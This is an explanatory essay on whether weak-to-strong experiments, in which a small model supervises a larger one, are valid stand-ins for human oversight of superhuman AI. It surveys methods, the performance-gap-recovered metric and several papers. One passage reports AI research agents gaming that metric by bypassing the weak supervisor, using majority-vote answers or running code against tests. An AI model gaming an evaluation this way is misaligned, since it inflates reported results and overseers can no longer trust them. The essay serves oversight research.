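# Judging whether a weak-to-strong experiment is a valid analogue of superhuman oversight

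## What a weak-to-strong experiment is and what it stands in for

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a less capable AI model supervises the training of a more capable one. This stands in for the harder case of humans training AI systems more capable than they are, on work the humans cannot reliably judge. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in December 2023. Its value depends on whether results from two current models are a good guide to what will happen when people supervise a superhuman model.

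### The problem

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the paper that introduced the method, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not confidently tell whether the program does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. OpenAI called humans "weak supervisors" relative to such a system in its public announcement of the paper, also titled *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

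In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. In finetuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. They may also train a reward model, which predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and use its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

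All of this depends on the human labels being right. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that finetuning treats every example answer as correct and RLHF treats the preference data as sound. Both assumptions fail once a task is too complex for experts to label, or once the model is good enough that experts miss the flaws in its answers.

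Studying the failure directly is awkward. Wherever people cannot judge the outputs, they cannot score the experiment either.

### The setup, step by step

Burns and colleagues got around this by replacing both parties with less capable stand-ins. A small model takes the place of the human and a large model takes the place of the superhuman AI, on tasks where the experimenters know the right answers. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, with pretraining compute that ranged over seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks converted to yes/no questions; chess puzzles, where the model must find the best next move; and the private data on human preferences that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT.

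For each task the procedure runs as follows.

1. Finetune the small model on ground truth, meaning the correct labels. This produces the supervisor. On the language benchmarks the researchers used one half of the data for this, and kept questions that shared a passage or premise together in the same half.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, which it has never seen. Some of these weak labels are wrong. On the yes/no tasks they are also "soft": the supervisor gives a probability, such as 0.8, where a person might give a flat yes.
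3. Finetune the large model on the weak labels. This is the student, and it gets no correct labels at any point.
4. Finetune a second copy of the large model on ground truth. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a measure of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its training signal.

The experimenters then score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on the same test questions, against the correct answers.

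The weak supervisor labels examples it was not trained on, because on its own training examples it could partly recite memorised answers, which would make its labels better than its competence warrants. Ansh, in the AI Alignment Forum post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, gives the general rule that only the weak model may train on correct labels from the task, because it is a proxy for a human who knows something about the task. The ceiling model is an exception, since it also trains on correct labels, but it is used only for comparison. Information about the correct labels can also leak in more subtly through the experimenters, who see the true scores while choosing between methods. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked against ground truth many times. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

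The student might not learn anything beyond its supervisor's level, because its training rewards it for reproducing the weak labels, errors included. Researchers hope it can do better by drawing on what it learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code presumably also has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which of the student's existing abilities is wanted, not teach the task. Researchers call this elicitation, and when the student ends up better than its labels, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

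### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues condense the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 74% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student closes 14 of them, so the PGR is 14/20 = 0.70. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would score 0, as EleutherAI notes in its replication of the experiment on open models. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

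PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. A supervisor at 78%, a student at 79.4% and a ceiling at 80% also give 0.70, though the student has gained only 1.4 points and ordinary noise in the test could account for much of that gain. When the gap closes altogether, PGR becomes meaningless. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

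The ceiling is also the result of one particular training run, so a carelessly trained ceiling model inflates the student's PGR. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward-model students an extra round of training on the text of the conversations, they gave the ceiling models the same extra round before computing PGR.

### What stands for what

| In the experiment | In the case it stands for |
|---|---|
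| Small model | Human supervisor |
| Large model | Superhuman AI |
| Small model's predictions | Human labels, demonstrations and judgements |
| Benchmark labels | The truth about the task, which nobody will have |
| Strong ceiling | The same AI trained on that truth, which nobody could do |
| PGR | A number nobody could calculate |

The lower half of the table shows an advantage that the experiment has over the real case. Jan Leike, a co-author of the original paper, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that applying the approach to tasks without ground truth involves a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he was not a fan of taking it. EleutherAI drew a similar lesson from results that varied considerably between datasets. Even if a model generalizes as desired, somebody has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than unaided human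 supervision.

People use the phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" both for this kind of experiment and for a family of training methods. A forum discussion, *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, proposes treating it as a model of the oversight problem that researchers can use to develop methods. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes it as a framework for testing such methods empirically. This affects how to judge a paper, because a test framework is good if methods that do well in it also do well in the situation it represents, while a training method only has to work.

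The framework also covers more than the original experiment. Scalable oversight methods strengthen the supervisor, for instance by letting a person consult an AI's critique of the answer under review. Weak-to-strong methods leave the supervisor unchanged and try to make the student generalize better from flawed labels. Ansh argues that researchers should compare the two on equal terms by withholding the ground truth in some domain, getting the best performance they can without it, and then scoring the result against it.

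### What makes a setup analogous

In an appendix on method, Burns and colleagues define an analogous setup as one whose results "do not rely on assumptions that will break down in the future", so that results today will probably be qualitatively similar to results later. The setup does not have to look like future oversight. The small language model that stands in for a human supervisor is very unlike a person, but this is harmless as long as the finding does not depend on the difference.

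Their example is prompting, or putting instructions or worked examples into the model's input without further training. They say that prompting encourages a model to produce some useful kind of human text, while finetuning encourages it to output what it has learned, however it learned it. A result that depends on prompting may therefore hold only if people have already written down the wanted behaviour somewhere, which is unlikely for superhuman work.

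"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" presents its setup as an incomplete analogy. It says the setup removes one large mismatch in earlier work, where humans supervised models weaker than themselves, but it names two that remain. The strong models may have seen the tasks in pretraining, and they may find a small model's mistakes harder to imitate than a future model would find human ones.

From this one can draw up requirements that an experiment might have to meet. Three are obvious candidates:

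1. The student outperforms its supervisor.
2. The supervisor is the only source of information about the target, that is, about which behaviour the experimenter wants.
3. The strong model did not already learn the task in pretraining.

The second mismatch on the authors' list suggests a further one, that the supervisor's errors resemble those a human would make.

None of these is obviously right as stated. Somerstep and colleagues use two formal conditions that overlap with the first two. With enough data, the student should converge on the target, which is a much stronger requirement than beating the supervisor. And neither the weak labels alone nor the pretrained model's own data alone should be enough to reach the target, since otherwise the task is trivial. On this view the strong model has to contribute some information of its own, so "only source of information" cannot mean that the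 student has no information at the start. The third candidate has the same difficulty. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues from theory and experiment that a strong model without pretraining fails to learn from a weak supervisor at all, so the requirement should not rule out pretraining as such.

A recent case shows why the second candidate is worth having in some form. Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to work on raising PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. On a set of mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to each problem was usually correct, so it skipped the supervisor and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. The researchers caught these entries and disqualified them, but PGR alone would not have revealed them,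 because it is calculated from three scores and doesn't record how the student got its score.

### Validity depends on the claim

Whether an experiment needs to meet a given requirement depends on what its authors conclude from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, bring this idea from psychological testing to machine learning. They treat validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score. A score supports an inference only together with further assumptions, and broader inferences need more of these assumptions. They also caution that conditions sufficient for an inference may not be necessary, and that weaker ones may be enough. This is a good reason to check whether a paper's conclusion depends on a requirement before failing the paper for not meeting it.

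The first claim, that students can exceed their supervisors, is only about what is possible, so one clean case establishes it. The experimenter needs a reliable test set, no correct labels leaking to the student, and a gain too large to be noise. The supervisor's mistakes do not have to resemble human mistakes to establish this claim.

The claim that method A beats method B requires more, because the ranking has to carry over to the case of interest, though the actual scores do not. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. Similarly, a mismatch can invalidate the comparison between A and B if it favours one of them, but not if it inflates both scores equally. Burns and colleagues suspect that exposure to the tasks in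 pretraining helps prompting more than it helps finetuning. If so, it would distort comparisons between the two.

Rankings of methods can fail to hold even between two present-day settings. In the study with the nine agents, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97. The agents' best method also did well on mathematics (0.94) but less well on code (0.47), and their second-best method made performance on code worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They ran only one trial, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge properly. Still, they think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of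 the particular models and data on which the agents found them.

"Human feedback will suffice" is by far the most demanding of the three claims. It concerns an absolute level of performance, so every mismatch that shifts the scores matters. It also requires a standard for "suffice", which PGR does not provide. The student in the worked example has a respectable PGR of 0.70 but still gets 26 questions in 100 wrong, an error rate that would be alarming in a model that decides whether code is safe to run. The claim also depends on assumptions that the experiment never tests. For their wider plan, Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models will not be deceptively aligned, meaning that they will not merely appear to share their developers' aims, but they do not think such assumptions hold by default.

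Their conclusion is closer to the opposite claim, that RLHF will probably scale poorly without further work. The mismatches they name are less of a problem for this conclusion because both would make the experiment easier than the real task, so a poor result is stronger evidence than a good one would be. However, part of the failure could come from using supervisors that were weaker than humans will be, since some of their experiments span seven orders of magnitude in effective compute and their plan may only require bridging about four. But their reward models also did poorly across small gaps.

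## First step: find out what the weak model passes to the strong one

Papers use "weak-to-strong" for at least five different procedures, and only some give the weak model a role like a human overseer's. So a reader has to find out what the strong model gets from the weak one before asking whether an experiment meets any of the candidate requirements.

| Procedure | What comes from the weak model | What happens to the strong model |
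|---|---|---|
| Training on weak supervision | Labels, demonstrations or preferences | Its weights change to fit them |
| Steering | Scores for possible next words or passages | Its weights stay fixed, but its output shifts as it writes |
| Correction or critique | A rewritten answer, or a report of what went wrong | Its weights stay fixed, and the new answer replaces the old one |
| Data selection | A ranking of training examples | It trains on the top-ranked examples, which some other party wrote |
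| Extrapolation | A point of reference, such as the weights of a less developed version | It moves further away from that point |

The original OpenAI experiment belongs in the top row. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) follows the same pattern. Several small models learn from correct answers to easy questions, then jointly write answers to hard questions, and the large model trains on those answers. The small models clearly stand for people who can handle the easy cases, and the hard questions stand for the cases beyond them.

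The other procedures need more care. In each, it is worth checking who plays the human, whether that party is less capable than the strong model at the target rather than in general, and where its signal came from. The weak model may have trained on ground truth, as in the original experiment, but it is a problem if the signal contains more than the human counterpart could know. For example, if a stronger model wrote the weak model's training data, the weak model may only be passing on the stronger model's judgement.

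The terms "supervisor" and "student" fit only when the strong model trains on the weak model's signal. In other experiments, "guide", "corrector" or "filter" is clearer.

### Steering a large model while it writes

The simplest kind of steering, emulated fine-tuning, needs a small model in two versions, one from before and one from after some tuning that made it behave as people prefer. At each step the large model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the two small models adjust it:

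$$\log p(y) = \log p_{\text{strong}}(y) + \beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{tuned small}}(y) - \log p_{\text{untuned small}}(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Here y is a candidate token, β sets how strongly the small pair affects the result, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the large model is continuing a film review and gives "hate" 60% and "love" 40%. The untuned small model gives each word 50%, while the tuned one gives "love" 80% and "hate" 20%. With β = 1, we multiply each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of tuned to untuned, which is 1.6 for "love" and 0.4 for "hate". After rescaling, "love" has about 73%. The subtraction removes whatever the small model would have predicted anyway and leaves only what the tuning changed.

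*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula as a baseline, with the weight written as 1/β. The formula works only if all three models divide text into the same tokens. The paper's own method avoids this requirement by choosing among passages the large model produces, without changing that model's probabilities. In the experiments on sentiment and summarization, the search keeps four partial answers at a time. The large model writes four five-token continuations of each, making sixteen candidates. The search scores each candidate by the log-probability of the whole text so far under the tuned small model minus its log-probability under the untuned one. It then keeps the best four and repeats until the answers are complete.

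The score makes sense because of a result in the theory of preference tuning. If tuning has found the best model for some reward r while staying close to its starting point, then

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x$$

Here β measures how strongly the tuning held the model to its starting point. The term that depends only on the prompt is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the difference between the two small models ranks answers just as the reward would. In practice, the tuning is imperfect, which makes the ranking imperfect too.

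Zhou and colleagues ran two kinds of test that deserve different verdicts. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a "gold" reward model's scores as the ground truth. They generated preferences from these scores, tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on those preferences, and used the tuned and untuned GPT-2 to steer larger models. They then scored the larger models' summaries with the gold model. Most of the larger models already summarized better than the tuned GPT-2, but its guidance still improved them, nearly to the level they reached when tuned directly on the gold preferences.

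This is a fair model of a weak overseer. GPT-2 stands in for the human and has an imperfect version of the truth, and direct tuning provides a strong ceiling. However, the comparison shows only that GPT-2 writes worse summaries, whereas the search uses it to judge them, and many people who write badly are decent judges of writing. To claim that the overseer is weak at overseeing, an experimenter would have to compare how accurately the small pair and the large model rank summaries.

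The better-known numbers come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. Steering with Zephyr, a tuned model with 7 billion parameters, raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models used for steering win only about 10% of the time on their own. All these win rates are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

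Zephyr passed GPT-4's preferences to the larger model, although it looks like the weak human here. Its developers tuned it on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels came from GPT-4, according to *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark's judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the model that supplied those labels. The experiment does show something useful, which is that preference tuning done once on a small model can improve a much larger one without further training, even when the larger one is only available through an interface that returns text. It isn't evidence that a party with worse judgement can oversee one with better judgement.

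### Correcting or criticizing the strong model's work

A corrector changes the large model's answer after it is finished. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a small model to take a question and another model's answer and write a better answer. They first teach it to copy answers unchanged, then to correct them where needed. They argue that a small model can do this for a large one because improving an existing answer is easier than producing a good one from nothing. Much human oversight also rests on the hope that correcting work is easier than producing it.

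They tested correctors of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on eleven models. The 7-billion version improved GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and its harmlessness by 26.9%. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons the corrected answers won minus the percentage they lost, as judged by GPT-4 and paid annotators.

The corrector stands in for the human and is certainly less capable than GPT-4 overall. But it was trained on corrections from GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators, so when it revises GPT-4's answers, it is partly applying what it learned from GPT-4. A comparison in the same paper suggests how much GPT-4 could have done unaided. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to criticize and revise its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, more than with the corrector, although harmlessness rose by only 15.3%.

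Aligner did less well on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Making an answer more polite or cautious may take little knowledge, but making it more accurate requires some. All three sizes of Aligner made GPT-4 slightly less reliable, by 0.2% to 1.2%. Weaker models became more reliable, Alpaca-7B by 10% to 17% and Llama2-70B-Chat by 9% to 11%. A small corrector can therefore help some larger models with facts, but Aligner did not help GPT-4, the strongest model in the set.

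Aligner shows that a small add-on can bring a large model's answers closer to a style that the add-on's makers specified with the help of other large models. Its structure is right for modeling oversight, but its training signal comes from the wrong source. Using only corrections from people or models less capable than the one being corrected could fix this.

In an appendix, Ji and colleagues also train larger models on the corrector's rewritten answers, so the larger models learn from weak demonstrations instead of having their answers corrected. Training on the 13-billion-parameter corrector's answers improved a 70-billion-parameter model's harmlessness by 61.6% and its helpfulness by 8.2%. The researchers point out that harmlessness is easier to improve, because a model can do it by refusing to answer. The corrections still come from the same original source, so the reservation about GPT-4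 applies here too.

A critic, unlike a corrector, reports a fault and leaves the strong model to fix it. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) pair a 4-billion-parameter critic with teams of agents built on Claude or GPT-4o models. One model divides a task into roles, several agents work through it in turn, and the critic reads the record. The critic identifies the agent that failed and the step that decided the failure, then proposes a correction, which the agents use. Ye and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization and consider it a promising route to scalable oversight.

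The critic did help. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agents, its feedback raised the score on college chemistry problems from 61.0% to 71.4%, and on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 46.6%. When the agents criticized themselves instead, the chemistry score was 63.4% and the AIME score fell to 16.7%. Ye and colleagues also checked whether any second attempt would have helped as much. On four benchmarks with GPT-4o, a plain retry reduced the error rate by an average of 0.2 percentage points, uninformative feedback by 1.3 and the critic's feedback by 7.1. The 7.1-point figure is a little less reliable because most of it comes from the 2024 AIME, where the gain amounts to five questions out of thirty. It is also based on a score of 35.0% on a data-analysis benchmark, but their main results give 31.2% for that benchmark.

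This is an awkward analogue because the critic is not weak at criticism. On Who&When, a benchmark for locating failures in the work of agent teams, the critic read whole records and named the right agent 60.8% of the time and the right step 32.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% and 24.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50.0% and 31.0% for GPT-4o. The critic's training data drew on four benchmarks, including Who&When, which may have helped it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better than the critic at finding the step when the models went through the record step by step, but the method doesn't use that setting.

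Claude 4 Opus, a more capable model than the agents in these tests, drafted the critic's training annotations. Five human experts then checked and rewrote them, and reinforcement learning rewarded the critic for agreeing with the final version. The critic is therefore a well-trained specialist, and the experiment shows that a small specialist can improve the work of larger generalists. This is useful to anyone building such systems, but oversight is harder when the critic finds fewer of the faults than the agents themselves could.

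### The case for counting oversight at run time

Steering and correction belong to the subject even though neither trains the strong model. Besides labeling a capable system's training data, the people who oversee it will approve or reject its plans, edit its drafts and choose among its proposals, and in each of these jobs they may understand the work less well than the system does. An experiment with a weak model as the reviewer is a sensible way to study whether their intervention makes the outcome better or worse. For a company that buys a finished model and cannot retrain it, this may even be a closer analogue than an experiment that trains the strong model.

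The wider use does change what an experiment has to measure. It has to compare how well the strong model and overseer perform as a pair with how well the strong model performs alone. The strong model alone should get the same number of attempts, since a second try often helps regardless of who asks for it. Ye and colleagues include a plain retry for this reason. Zhou and colleagues give the same number of samples to their search and to the simpler method of picking the best of several complete answers.

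A student can avoid learning some of its supervisor's errors, but when a run-time corrector replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, the user gets the wrong one. The strong model is also unchanged once the corrector is removed. A good result with a corrector is therefore little evidence that a model trained on flawed human labels would generalize well. Nor does a student's success show that its supervisor would be a good corrector, since students might learn well from labels by a model that would make answers worse by editing them.

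It seems best to accept run-time studies as studies of weak oversight, but not to call them studies of generalization. Zhou and colleagues' summarization experiment qualifies as a study of weak oversight. Aligner and the critic would also qualify if their training data came from parties no more capable than the overseers they are meant to represent.

### Selecting the training data

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, use GPT-2 to pick the examples on which a larger model trains. The examples are instructions paired with answers, and GPT-2 grades their difficulty with a simple ratio:

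$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

IFD stands for instruction-following difficulty, x is the instruction and y is the answer. PPL is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text and can be read as the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step. If GPT-2's perplexity on an answer is 10 without the instruction and 6 with it, the IFD is 0.6, and the instruction helped a lot. A ratio near 1 means the instruction barely helped, which the method treats as a sign that the example is difficult and therefore informative. The method discards examples with a ratio of 1 or above and keeps the highest-scoring few percent of the rest.

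Alpaca is a collection of 52,000 such examples. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on the 5% that GPT-2 selected, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the result to the same model trained on all of the data. The score was 1.13, where 1 means an even match. Training on a random 5% scored 0.94, so GPT-2's selection contributed to the result. Three human judges also compared the filtered and full-data models on 100 instructions. By majority vote, they preferred the filtered model on 50, the full-data model on 32 and neither on 18.

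No part of this experiment clearly plays the human's role. GPT-2 is far weaker than LLaMA2 and wasn't tuned for the task, so its signal doesn't depend on help from stronger models. But that signal contains almost no information about how LLaMA2 should behave. That information comes from the training answers, which were written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 or, in a second version of the dataset, by GPT-4. GPT-2 only selects which answers to use, and its ratio doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

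The comparison of filters supports the same conclusion. When LLaMA2-7B graded the examples for its own training, the score rose to 1.30, but filtering took 161 minutes instead of 8. The strong model therefore does this job better, and GPT-2 is a faster substitute. In oversight, however, people can't simply let the strong model choose. Li and colleagues found that models of very different sizes rank examples by difficulty in a broadly similar order. This may save computing time, but it has little bearing on whether weak supervisors can direct strong students.

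Data selection could model oversight if the pool held several answers to each question, some right and some wrong, and the weak model had to pick the right ones. Its choices would then amount to preference labels, and the experiment would belong with training on weak supervision, whatever it was called.

### Extrapolating from a weaker version to a stronger one

Zheng and colleagues' method, ExPO, involves no second model in the usual sense. It takes the weights of a model before preference tuning (θ_initial) and after it (θ_aligned), and continues in the same direction:

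$$\theta = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{initial}})$$

If tuning moved some weight from 1.00 to 1.10 and α is 0.3, the new value is 1.13. The method does this for every weight at once and needs no further training. It can work because developers usually keep the tuned model close to its starting point on purpose, so moving the weights a little further in the same direction may improve it more.

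On AlpacaEval 2.0, ExPO raised the win rate of Tulu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, from 21.2% to 25.7%. In a controlled test, extrapolation raised the win rate of a model trained on a fifth of the preference data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of the model trained on all of it. The method failed when the two sets of weights came from separately trained models, or when the step between them was ordinary instruction tuning.

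The "weak" models here are two checkpoints of the same network, and the "strong" model is extrapolated from them. Neither checkpoint judges anything, so the information about what people want comes from the earlier preference tuning, which for several of the models relied on GPT-4's labels, and from an outside reward model that the researchers used to choose α. The published version, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), drops "weak-to-strong" from its title, which seems right.

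Its finding that extrapolation amplifies whatever the model learned in tuning, including mistakes, should still interest people who study oversight. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and in a model trained on 40% of the data, even a small α made the answers much longer without a lasting improvement in quality. If a supervisor's preferences are consistently biased, extrapolating from a model tuned on them will amplify the bias.

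Bai, Sugiyama and Xie (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection*, extrapolate the outputs of image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. Their method has the strong model remove some noise, then runs the weak model's step backwards to put noise back, and then lets the strong model continue. If both models were identical, the two moves would cancel out. Since they differ, the picture shifts by an amount proportional to

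$$\nabla \log p_{\text{strong}}(x) - \nabla \log p_{\text{weak}}(x),$$

where each term is the direction in which the picture x would become more probable according to that model. The net effect is a push away from what the weak model would have drawn.

In one demonstration the researchers trained the strong model on 5,000 pictures of horses and 2,500 of cars, and the weak one on 5,000 horses and 500 cars. Combining the two models produced horses and cars in nearly equal numbers, which neither did alone. But the method assumes that going from the weak model to the strong one brings the ratio closer to the truth. If the real world contained two horses for every car, the strong model would already have been right, and the method would have moved it away from the correct ratio. The weak model here is an example of what to avoid. A human overseer in that position would be someone whose opinion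 the system consults in order to do the opposite, so the experiment has no bearing on oversight.

The last case is easy to misclassify because the weak model's predictions do enter the strong model's training. In *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model is an earlier checkpoint of the strong one. During training, the method blends the two models' scores for each possible next token and rewards the blend for predicting the correct token. The earlier checkpoint still gives some credit to wrong tokens that the later one has almost ruled out, so the blend gives those tokens more weight and training pushes harder against them. Developers discard the weak model after training. Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 5.9 points on mathematics over ordinary finetuning, and say explicitly that the weak model is not a teacher to imitate. The strong model's training target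 at every step is ground truth, the correct token from the dataset, so the experiment isn't evidence of how a model would learn from people who don't know the answer.

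## Does the student have to outperform its supervisor?

"The student outperforms its supervisor" can mean that the strong model could do better than its supervisor, which is a condition on the experiment's design, or that it did do better after training on the weak labels, which is a result. A valid experiment requires only the first, so the strong ceiling has to be well above the supervisor's score. Whether the student then does better is usually what the experiment is meant to find out.

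### What counts as a stronger model

A superhuman AI could outperform its overseers if trained properly, so the student in the experiment must also have the potential to outperform its supervisor. A student may lack that potential even if it is the larger model. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a theoretical case in which a strong model starts from random weights and learns nothing useful even from correct labels, so its best possible performance is below the weak supervisor's. An experiment on such a pair has no performance gap to recover, and we can learn nothing about weak supervision from the student's failure.

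The strong model's score before training is also a poor guide to which model is stronger. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that a small model tuned to follow instructions, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct, may beat the untuned Llama 3 70B but lose to it once the larger model is tuned too. Students often start out behind their supervisors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Before training, the students averaged 75.1%, about four points less than their supervisors. The students' ceiling was 86.3%, so it makes sense to call them the stronger models.

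The source of the gap also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student can outperform a teacher with exactly the same capacity. Such a student could have a higher ceiling simply because the teacher learned from too little data. This would reasonably model an overseer who needs more instruction, but people overseeing a superhuman system may be unable to follow its work however much instruction they get.

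### Why a student can fail in a sound experiment

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive a formula that separates the two conditions neatly. They assume a simple linear student which, given any set of labels, learns the closest match it is able to represent. The supervisor's error then has two parts. The student can represent one part and learns it. It can't represent the other, so it filters that part out. If A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels, then, with all errors measured as average squared errors,

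$$\text{supervisor's error} = \text{learned part} + \text{filtered part}$$

$$\text{student's error} = \text{learned part} + A$$

The ceiling is above the supervisor whenever A is smaller than the two parts together. The student outperforms its supervisor only when A is smaller than the filtered part alone. So a ceiling above the supervisor is necessary for success in this model but not sufficient, because the student may learn most of the supervisor's error.

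In one of their examples, the same task has two possible truths. The inputs, the supervisor's labels, the trained student and the ceiling model's error of 1 are the same under both. Under the first truth, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student does worse. Under the second, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student does better. Nobody could tell which truth held without some correct labels, however much unlabelled data they had. If only successful experiments counted as valid, this one would be invalid under the first truth and valid under the second, even though the researchers had done exactly the same things.

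For classifiers in general, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related limit:

$$\text{student's error} \ge \text{supervisor's error} - C\sqrt{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here C is a constant, and the disagreement measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the supervisor's. A student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, but its training rewards agreement. The disagreement also limits how much worse than its supervisor the student can become.

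### Which failures are informative

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests image classifiers when the pictures the weak model labels differ from the ones it learned from. Some of these pictures come from ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet benchmark with corruptions such as blur and noise. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. These failures are relevant because people overseeing a superhuman system will also have to judge cases unlike those they learned from. If the researchers had discarded the 11 cases as invalid, they would have had no failures to report.

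Other failures are harder to interpret, such as the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where one of the automated researchers' methods brought no clear improvement. The method corrects weak labels by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences. Wen and colleagues extracted those preferences in only one way, by making the model choose A or B in a single token, and the preferences were too faint to correct the labels much. Letting the model reason before it chose might have worked better. A null result like this may therefore be due more to how the preferences were extracted than to weak supervision.

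One reason to want the student to outperform its supervisor is that a bug or a badly chosen setting can easily make it fail, while it takes a more unusual mistake, such as a leak of correct labels, to make it succeed. The other is that some papers claim that oversight can get a model to perform above the overseer's own level, and a student that ends up at or below its supervisor's level doesn't support that claim, however good the design. Both points seem right to me as demands on evidence, but neither makes a failed experiment invalid. A paper that makes this claim has to show a student outperforming its supervisor, and a paper that reports a failure has to show that the ceiling was high and the training competent.

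With several supervisors, "outperform" also becomes ambiguous. Li and Cai distinguish between beating the combined labels the student trained on, beating the best single supervisor, and matching the ceiling. They prove that none of these implies another. A student might beat the average of several mediocre supervisors and still be worse than the best of them.

### What students have achieved

There is good evidence that students can outperform their supervisors. On the 22 language benchmarks in the original experiment, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, and often more than 50% with the largest students. The share recovered rose with better supervisors and larger students, whereas on chess puzzles larger students recovered less.

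Students did much worse at reward modelling, usually recovering about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was close to them in size. This is arguably the most important result in the paper, since RLHF depends on reward models. It is also nearly a failure, so a rule that counted only clear successes might exclude it.

Part of the shortfall comes from students learning their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues measured the effect by stopping training when accuracy peaked, as judged against the correct answers. This added about 5 percentage points to PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks. A real overseer couldn't do this, so these gains estimate how much overfitting lowers PGR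 and shouldn't count towards a method's score.

The method that helped most on the language benchmarks, the auxiliary confidence loss, gives the student some credit for sticking to its own opinion:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

For a yes/no question x, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, which penalizes predictions that don't fit a target. The last term, f̂_t(x), is the student's own answer converted to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

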